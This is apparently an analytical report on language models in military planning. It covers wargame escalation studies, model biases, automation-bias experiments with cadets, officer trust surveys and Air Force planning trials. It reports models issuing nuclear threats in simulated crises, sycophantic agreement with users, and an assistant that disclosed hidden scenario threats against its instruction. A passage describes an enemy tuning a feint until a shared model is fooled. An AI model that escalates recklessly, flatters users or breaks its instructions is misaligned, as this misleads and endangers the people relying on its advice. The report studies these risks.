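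Language models have also overcome part of the memory problem. The longest set of documents in *MA-Bench* has 243,000 characters, or about 60,000 tokens, and every model received its documents in full. The low scores therefore came from how the models used the text rather than from a lack of room for it. A model can still use the previous day's decisions only if the system saves them and puts them back into the prompt.

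It is less clear whether models have improved at geography. The staff college gave its assistant a graphic with grid references to compensate for the model's poor spatial reasoning. In the COA-GPT experiment, the text-only version beat earlier AI methods, but a version that also saw a satellite image with the units marked on it did no better than those methods until it received feedback. That version used GPT-4 Vision, which is now an old model. *MA-Bench* and *WARBENCH* tested newer models on written scenarios, so their results can't show how well those models read a map.

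### Playing the enemy

Staffs might also use a model to predict an opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University in which a model that the report calls ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game had five turns and covered about a day.

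The prompt weighted Russian institutions such as the defence ministry and subtracted a penalty for escalation, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to make one national decision each turn. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, stopped Arctic oil exports and staged video footage to make the boarding look like aggression. The allied players then disagreed about whether to continue.

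The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic but thought the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and it once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the training text and partly to the escalation penalty. The game can't separate these causes, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

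Other models have been much less cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises and measured escalation on a scale where 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was around 850 in both. All three models threatened nuclear use, but they differed greatly in how readily they carried out the threat. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because of a simulated accident.

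A staff that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it restrained. Its change in behavior when games had a deadline might not be a bias, since a player can have a real reason to act before time runs out. But wars, unlike most wargames, don't stop at a fixed time, so a model that reacts this strongly to the end of a game could give badly wrong advice in a real war.

Comparisons of language models with people have had mixed results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. Doumanas and colleagues add that the models in that study mostly chose similar strategies to the experts but were more inclined to choose pre-emptive strikes and autonomous weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human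 participants, and found that both groups chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. The increase was largest for Gemini and Claude and fairly small for ChatGPT, with people in between.

These results don't support a general rule that AI escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier simulations in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, but it cites a comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To find out how aggressive an AI adviser is, an officer has to test that model with the prompt the staff will use, and the result may not hold for the next version.

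### Biases in the models themselves

A test for bias compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. To test for anchoring, a researcher could ask a model how long a river crossing will take and mention that the previous officer estimated six hours, then repeat the prompt with an estimate of 18 hours. If the model answers ten hours to the first prompt and 13 to the second, the 12-hour difference between the anchors has moved its answer by three hours, a quarter of that difference. None of the planning tests described above made such a comparison. The anchoring at the Army War College in July 2025 affected the officers who read Donovan's plan, and does not show whether GPT-4o itself can be anchored.

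Doumanas and colleagues cite further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an open-ended wargame. The models' answers changed with the phrasing of the prompt, but they also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Comparing several runs of the same prompt would reduce this random variation, but it would not remove the effect of phrasing.

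The language of the prompt may also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites research from 2024 in which Arabic and English prompts produced different value judgments, and raises the question of whether changing the language could make models more restrained about nuclear weapons. In an alliance, two headquarters could put the same question to the same model in different languages and receive different advice, and neither would have reason to suspect that the language caused the difference.

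The closest evidence on order effects is still the medical study of reordered clinical information. Researchers could easily repeat the Patriot experiment on a model at almost no cost, and unlike an officer, the model would retain nothing from the first attempt.

*MA-Bench* found a fault that resembles overconfidence. Its requirements included traps, such as an unconfirmed report that a careless planner might treat as fact. The models fell into 44 per cent of these traps in the part of the brief that lists known facts. That is worrying in an assistant meant to keep an intelligence section honest about uncertainty. The exact figure is doubtful, because graders agreed less about these mistakes than about other items.

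Sycophancy, or agreeing with users because they seem to want agreement, would be the most damaging bias in a model meant to challenge the staff. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often like being told they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering. If an intelligence officer favours the northern avenue of approach and asks a sycophantic model for a second opinion, the model's agreement will make the officer more confident without adding any information.

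The planning tests barely examine whether models agree with an officer's favourite theory. *MA-Bench* gave the models orders and documents but no such theory. A simple extension would add a sentence saying that the chief of staff expects an attack in the north, change "north" to "south" in a second version, and count how many of the model's conclusions match the chief of staff's expectation. Asking a model to simulate a staff debate may not solve the problem. According to Doumanas and colleagues, the simulated discussions in Lamparth's study reached a superficial consensus without the real arguments that people had. Systems in which copies of one model play all the staff sections may have the same weakness.

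A model can also stay within the limits of a question when no one has expressed an opinion. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025 in which student strategists wrote a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. But Taiwan must appear very often in the text that GPT-4o learned from, so a lack of precedent is an unlikely explanation. The model may have kept to the problem as the students had set it out, and it might have raised Taiwan if they had asked what they had left out.

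### When several staffs use one model

Suppose four brigades face the same enemy feint, and each staff has a 20 per cent chance of falling for it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are fooled is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. If all four follow the same model, and it has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, that chance rises to one in five. The average number of brigades fooled is 0.8 in both cases, so a study of individual staffs would find no difference. But the chance that all four are fooled together matters greatly to the division above them, because one brigade that sees through the feint can warn the other three.

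Real staffs would fall between these extremes. They receive different reports and write different prompts, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. But a division's review of its brigades' plans loses much of its value if it uses the model that helped write them. Updates also reach many users at once, so a change that makes a model more agreeable could affect every headquarters in the same week.

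Buying models from several companies may help less than expected. In *MA-Bench*, every model did worst on the requirements that needed inference, and all had a similar mix of omissions and other errors. If two models each miss two thirds of those requirements independently, about 44 per cent will be missed by both. If they miss the same ones, 67 per cent will be missed by both and the second model adds nothing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do not report the overlap, but they have released every verdict, so anyone can calculate it.

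In that study, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the same briefs. Their agreement with one another was between 0.61 and 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of human planners averaged 0.43, and the models' agreement with the planners' majority view was only 0.34 to 0.54. The human comparison used a much smaller sample, and models may apply written rules more consistently than people do. Still, the results hint that a staff wanting an independent second opinion might get more from another officer than from another company's model.

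Sharing a model also makes deception easier. Wilcox and Pfaff point out that commercial pressures leave the military with the same models that the public uses. An enemy can use those models too. Before moving any forces, it could write the reports that a planned feint would generate, feed them to the model and adjust the feint until the model predicts an attack in the wrong place.

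## Experiments on when military personnel accept machine advice

A language model's advice can help or do harm only if officers accept it. Researchers can study whether they accept it without using a real model. They write the advice themselves, make some of it wrong, tell participants that an AI produced it, and see who changes their mind.

### Cadets judging aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets classified pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape with a guide. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to check the answer for themselves. In the five harder rounds,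 the picture completely hid one of the three features.

The experiment had nine conditions. In eight, cadets gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. These eight conditions differed in whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, the team could not reach the cadet, so the first answer stood.

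For comparison, the researchers used 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries. Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Officers under pressure to act quickly might defer to a machine, but West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and the responsible use of military technology.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds. The researchers recorded automation bias when someone changed an answer to match wrong advice, and "algorithm aversion" when someone did not follow correct advice. By these definitions, the cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Rates of aversion were almost the same for both groups, at 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

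A second analysis covered only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), and the intervals do not overlap.

### What the percentages count

The two sets of figures for automation bias differ mainly because they divide by different totals. The cadets' 3.9 per cent is 20 of 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the experiment should give about 524 trials with AI advice, so the 516 must include right advice as well as wrong. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 trials, or 8 per cent, and the public in 143 of about 796, or 18 per cent. These rates nearly match the adjusted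 ones. They are also better to quote because they exclude trials with right advice, in which automation bias could not occur.

| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of wrong advice (assuming half was wrong) | 8% | 18% |
| Recorded as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
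| The same, as a share of right advice (assuming half was right) | 89% | 90% |

A more serious problem with the aversion figure is that, judging by its counts, the study seems to have recorded aversion even when cadets had already given the right answer and then received right advice, so had nothing to change. Otherwise, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89 per cent of the trials with right advice. That is not credible for a choice between two answers that they got right 77 per cent of the time in practice.

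The practice scores give a rough idea of what the aversion figure conceals. Suppose each group started right as often as it had in practice, which was 77 per cent for the cadets and 52 per cent for the public. About 59 of the cadets' trials with right advice would then have offered a real correction, and they accepted 29 of these, or about half. The public would have accepted 78 out of 382, or a fifth. When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, the cadets would have given way 10 per cent of the time and the public 35 per cent. (The cadets' two rates happen to be close to those in the earlier worked example of team accuracy.)

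The public's reported rates are hard to believe because they would mean that people took wrong advice more readily than right advice. If practice had helped and the public's first answers were right 65 per cent of the time, both rates would be 28 per cent. The paper's overall switching rates also conflict. They are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in the tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the text.

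The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often still holds. But Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups were about equally reluctant to follow right advice, and the aversion figures can't support that. The cadets may have been much better at accepting corrections.

The researchers made the "AI" advice right or wrong at random, so it was no more accurate than a coin flip, and a cadet who always ignored it would have lost nothing. Because the cadets were better at the task than the machine, ignoring its advice was not algorithm aversion in the usual sense.

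Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Listening more to a tested system is sensible, since testing usually removes faults, but it made nobody more accurate in this experiment because the supposedly tested adviser was wrong just as often.

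### Why the cadets followed less bad advice

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis offers little support for the role of AI exposure. Cadets scored higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice.

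The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape will reject a wrong answer even if they know nothing about AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are too few for this to remove the whole effect of skill. If every cadet had the same 77 per cent chance of getting each practice picture right, the variance in their scores would still be about two thirds of what was observed. The equivalent share for the public is about four fifths.

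The date of the surveys could also matter. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's understanding of AI changed little between 2022 and 2025. The first point is fair for the initial answer, but less so for the decision to change it after getting an AI's advice. By 2025 many students had probably seen a chatbot confidently give a false answer. Surveying American civilian students in 2025 would have removed this doubt, and also the doubt that comes from comparing one American academy with nine countries. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529, and the 236 who took part earned a small amount of course credit.

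The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Every recommendation named an answer, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as when an intelligence officer overlooks a convoy because the software did not flag it. Staff officers may make such errors often, because much of the value of software that screens 300 reports is that they can skip, say, 290 of them.

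Cadets also differ from staff officers. Those in the experiment were about 22 years old and matched three features against a guide in a few seconds. A major on a brigade staff may have an hour to assess a persuasive page of reasoning, with no guide that contains the answer. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants, the other services and officers later in their careers.

### A little knowledge of AI

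Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They measured background in AI with two quiz questions and questions about what people had read, used and programmed.

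When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This matches the expected shape, but the percentages do not measure bias, because they include changes in response to both right and wrong advice. Judged by switching alone, the people with the most background would count as the most averse, although the theory describes them as well calibrated.

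Better evidence comes from a smaller analysis of people who had done badly during practice, which separated changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one. Among those with little background in AI, around half of the changes were corrections, as would be expected if people guessed and then changed their answers at random. Among those with the most background, the share approached 70 per cent, which suggests that they were judging the advice rather than just accepting less of it.

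The upper end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right. The survey also compares different people at one time, so it can't show how one person changes as they learn more. If the curve does describe learning, a one-day course for staff officers who know nothing about AI could make them rely on it more before further study made them more discerning. An army that teaches AI briefly should therefore test how officers respond to wrong advice after the course, as well as what they remember.

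People also changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Staff at a headquarters trying out an unfinished AI system may therefore follow its advice more readily than a trainee's.

### Learning from losses

Participants in the aircraft experiments make one judgment at a time. But a staff takes advice from several sources over hours or days, and only later learns whether the plan worked. It then has to decide which source to trust less next time.

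Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval game and 26 people who played video games. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. Each player commanded five aircraft, which could defend the player's carrier or attack the enemy's. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another how many should attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Each person played six games of up to seven minutes.

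The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser's approach was to launch them all immediately. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. The equivalent at a brigade headquarters would be a commander who stops following the intelligence model's advice after a crossing fails because the logistics software underestimated the fuel needed.

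Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, but they inferred the blame from the players' moves. They asked players after each game how far they trusted each adviser but have not yet analysed the answers. A player who holds back attacking aircraft after a loss may want a reserve without blaming the attack adviser. The "best" defence was only the one that scored highest in these games. Players who departed from the advice also faced different situations and received different advice from then on, so players did not all have the same mistakes to identify.

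The experiment put the well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and the poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores were higher. A player who judged the advisers by the final score could therefore easily have learned to trust the wrong ones. The same could happen in a war if a division gives its best software to the brigade with the hardest task.

### What officers say about trust

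Surveys of attitudes are cheaper than experiments on behaviour and can reach senior people. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services will choose their generals and admirals from officers educated at these colleges. According to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary of the research for the Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

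The survey was a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. Every description specified nine attributes, and a computer chose each of them at random:

- where the technology operates (on the ground, in the air or in space)
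- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulates it
- which other country has adopted it

After each description, the officer rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.68 across all descriptions in which humans and machine shared control, and 0.59 across all those with full autonomy. Because the other details in the descriptions were randomized, the difference of 0.09, or about a third of a point on the original scale, estimates the effect of autonomy alone.

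Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale, between the lowest number of deaths and the highest. Trust did not clearly differ with where the technology operated or whether China or Russia also had it. Many officers accepted AI but had firm reservations, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

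The method is good at separating the influence of one attribute from another, which a direct question such as "How important is precision to you?" does badly. It is less clear that the ratings measure trust, which Lushenko defines as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A system that kills a thousand civilians may be performing as reliably as its designers predicted, so the size of the effect of civilian deaths on the ratings suggests that the officers were partly rating whether they approved of the outcome.

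The survey also has less to do with staff work than its title implies. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions and expects them to hold at lower levels too. But the officers never saw a plan, an estimate or a recommendation, and most of the attributes describe equipment and its effects on the battlefield. An officer who distrusts an autonomous drone might still let a language model draft the fuel annex.

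In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed greatly to the mission. In 2024 Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow published a study of US cadets' attitudes to AI, which Kahn and colleagues cite as evidence that such groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it.

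### Why stated trust does not measure reliance

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, although the 2023 survey might suggest that cadets are prone to automation bias. The two results do not contradict each other, because different cadets answered different questions, but they show that predicting behaviour from attitudes is risky.

The West Point experiment measured both trust in AI and reliance on its advice in the same people. On a questionnaire about AI, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59. If trust determined reliance, the cadets would have followed the AI slightly more often than the public. The trust scores also did not predict which individuals followed wrong advice.

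One reason is that a general score can combine opposite opinions. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and much less likely to find it sinister. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree. Beliefs about accuracy matter most when someone is deciding whether to change an answer, but accuracy was only one of seven items in the score.

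Officers may also use a system that they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment at the two war colleges, which varied whether an AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised it. When AI made tactical decisions under machine supervision, officers supported its adoption more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences. An officer whose commander has ordered the staff to use a planning tool will rely on it even if they would report distrusting it in a survey.

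Trust mattered in the nine-country survey, where people with above-average trust in AI were more likely to follow an AI described as extensively tested than one described as still in testing. The description made little difference to people with below-average trust. Trust may also determine whether an officer opens the software at all. The aircraft experiments could not detect that effect because they showed the advice to everyone in the AI conditions.

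Even a direct measure of reliance can mislead if it ignores whether the advice was right. Suppose two officers each receive 20 recommendations that contradict their first answers, ten right and ten wrong. One accepts only the ten right ones, and the other accepts five of each. Both rely on the machine equally often, and both might describe their trust as moderate, but the first ends up with 20 right answers and the second with ten. To tell them apart, researchers have to report separately how often people gave up right answers and how often they accepted corrections, as in the two-choice model.

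### Training and design against automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, already urges states to train users of military AI to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point result is encouraging for that policy, but it compares people who chose a military education with people who did not. A proper test would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to the training, then give all of them the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

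In both aircraft experiments, all participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, which is one of the simplest safeguards. The young people in the public sample still gave way to wrong advice in about 18 per cent of the trials that contained it, even though they could have checked the picture. Since nobody saw the advice first, these experiments can't show how much the safeguard helps.

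Explaining the advice is another popular idea with a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Parakh and Feigh also cite research in which explanations strengthened anchoring. For a staff, these findings favour software that links each claim to the original report, so that officers can check it, over software that adds a fluent paragraph of reasons, which may merely persuade them.

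Another common design shows users how confident an adviser is in its recommendation. Half of Parakh and Feigh's players saw this for each adviser, but the researchers combined the two groups in their analysis, so the results do not show whether displaying confidence helped.

Early experience with a system also affects how much people rely on it. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, described by Parakh and Feigh, people judged whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Those who saw the AI give correct answers at the start relied on it more, and showed stronger automation bias, than those who saw it make mistakes first. A flawless demonstration may therefore be a poor way to introduce a system to a staff. Trainers could include some faulty recommendations in the first exercise, though too many might teach officers to reject good advice.

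Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who checks 100 recommendations and finds two mistakes will soon stop checking. The more accurate system may still leave fewer errors in the plans, even though automation bias is worse. For example, if a system makes five mistakes in 100 recommendations and the officer misses 90 per cent of them, 4.5 get through. If another system makes 25 mistakes and the officer misses 40 per cent, ten get through. The danger is that the officer will trust the accurate system just as much when an enemy feint makes it fail.

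Training individuals also can't correct a headquarters where the procedure is to defer to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice in Patriot units was to favour the automated settings. An operator who followed it was obeying the organisation, and might have shown no problem on a test of personal susceptibility to automation bias.

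## Trials of planning with AI assistants, from laboratory to exercise

In the aircraft experiments, people received one recommendation about one picture. An officer who plans with an AI assistant has to read its output, decide which parts to use and keep up with everything else. Since 2025, companies, armed forces and staff colleges have tried this in settings ranging from a meeting room with one volunteer at a keyboard to a wargame with 32 officers. Most of these trials measured how fast people worked, how much they produced or whether their plans were workable, all of which can improve without the staff becoming any less biased.

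### Guarding a site with an assistant

The most carefully controlled trial took place at the British branch of CAE, a company that makes military simulators, with advice from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated secure site beside a waterway. Each used a computer map to direct a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. When a threat appeared, they sent a unit to investigate, read its report and then sent whichever unit could resolve the problem. For example, a suspicious figure near the fence might be an attacker, or a lost civilian whom the guard could help.

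Each participant completed four sessions of about ten minutes. Two sessions had five threats, one after another, and two had 14 that could overlap. In one session of each kind, a language-model assistant suggested the next step as the situation changed and answered typed questions. The researchers varied the session order so that practice would not favour one condition.

An eye tracker below the screen recorded how long participants looked at the map, the unit reports and the assistant. After each session, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a 1988 workload questionnaire that asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 100, giving more weight to the aspects that participants ranked as important. The simulation recorded which threats participants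 investigated and resolved.

| Average per person | 5 threats, alone | 5 threats, with assistant | 14 threats, alone | 14 threats, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds looking at the map | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |
| Seconds looking at unit reports | 113 | 74 | 92 | 65 |
| Seconds looking at the assistant | – | 109 | – | 92 |
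| Workload score | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

In the harder sessions, people investigated 83.6 per cent of the threats when working alone and 67.1 per cent with the assistant, a difference of about two threats per session. With only ten people, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25 percentage points. Price and colleagues blame distraction, and the eye tracking supports this explanation. With the assistant, people spent 26 per cent less time looking at the map in the easier sessions and 19 per cent less in the harder ones. They spent a minute and a half or more looking at the assistant, almost all of it taken from the other two windows. On average they asked it only about one real question per session, so they probably spent most of that time reading its suggestions.

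People resolved just under six of the 14 threats with or without the assistant. Those with it therefore resolved about 62 per cent of the threats they investigated, compared with 50 per cent for those without it. The assistant may have helped them resolve the threats they had started investigating, or they may have had more units free because they had investigated fewer. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable overall. That fits the number of threats resolved but not the number investigated, which matters because a guard force can't tell a false alarm from an attack without investigating.

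The assistant did not reduce workload either. Average workload scores were higher with it at both levels of demand, although the difference could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that it increased time pressure. Participants also trusted the assistant less in the harder sessions, when they most needed help (52.5 out of 100, compared with 70 in the easier sessions).

Users had some reason to distrust the assistant. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, although there was water to the north, and told one user that more armed units were available when its instructions listed only one. It also had access to the scenario files and sometimes revealed coming threats when users asked, despite an instruction not to. Anyone who exploited this fault had an unfair advantage, yet sessions with the assistant still produced no better results than those without it.

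The trial is a poor guide to how a trained staff would perform. The participants were novices who had to learn both the simulation and the assistant in one 90-minute visit. The right response to most threats was to send a suitable unit and leave it there, so good advice could add little. The assistant also lacked information on where the units were. The researchers had invited participants to use it however they wished, to help find its limitations, which may have encouraged them to give it more attention than it deserved. The assistant ran on OpenAI models from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but people would still have to read their output.

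The paper's statistics also contain errors. An F value gets larger as an effect stands out more clearly from random variation. For the time people spent looking at unit reports, the paper gives an F of 0.37 and a p-value of 0.001, but with the degrees of freedom printed beside it, an F that small would give a p-value above 0.5. Those degrees of freedom are also wrong for ten people who each did all four sessions. The fall in investigated threats does not depend on these figures, because the researchers tested it separately by comparing each person's two harder sessions, and the numbers for that test are consistent. CAE also built the assistant and the simulation, so it had reason to hope for a better result.

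The study did not measure bias, although the researchers could easily have tested for an order effect by varying which of two reports about an intruder arrived first.

Other researchers have started to measure workload but have not yet compared it with and without AI. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot in which four Brazilian Air Force image analysts filled in a shorter version of the NASA questionnaire after writing a standard report by hand. They did not repeat the task with AI, so their scores provide a baseline for a later trial but no evidence that the software saves effort.

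### The US Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has tested planning software with battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week events in Las Vegas where software companies write tools alongside battle managers. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each 2025 sprint concentrated on one of them.

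In the first sprint, in April 2025, crews decided how to respond to something they had detected, such as by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the new tools. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, the average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools, and the software made about as many errors as people did. Because every crew did the unaided scenario first, practice probably explains some of the gain in speed, but hardly all of it.

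The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a known target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense, in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), calculated that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, says that it was 16 times as fast. The ratio of the two total times is 120. The software was much faster by all three measures, so whether its plans would have worked matters more than the exact ratio.

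Some of the software's recommendations would not work. In the general's example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather was cloudy. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

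Even when AI tools are as accurate as human planners, their plans can take more work to check because there are more of them. If 70 per cent of plans are viable whoever writes them, a crew that writes three by hand has about one bad plan to find, while a crew that receives ten has three. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, of which about 90 would be bad at that rate. Checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, much longer than the crews needed to plan by hand. In practice the tools ranked their suggestions and battle managers chose from the list, so the most useful measure would be how often the top few suggestions were viable, but the published results cover the output as a whole.

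In the third sprint, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce fuller plans that included supporting forces such as refuelling aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an account by Henley, an Air Force public affairs official, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

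Ohlund explained some of this gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship or investigating a strange electronic signal, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of background, but people forgot or misremembered parts under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also tidied every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund added that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

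These caveats suggest that the 48 per cent mostly reflects memory, training and time. A crew planning a familiar air strike on its own network might have done much better. A low score per plan may also matter less than it seems, because the commander needs only one good plan and somebody who can recognise it. If a crew offers three plans, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one will be viable 86 per cent of the time.

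The 97 per cent figure has a different weakness, because it is the score of the best of six tools and a top score often partly reflects luck. If six equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top tool would score about 91 per cent on average. The Air Force could remove the effect of luck in picking the winner by retesting it on new problems, and could make the comparison fairer by comparing the winner with the best crew. Weather may also have been an easier test than in July, because the simulation could not fully include it and people added events such as airfield closures by hand.

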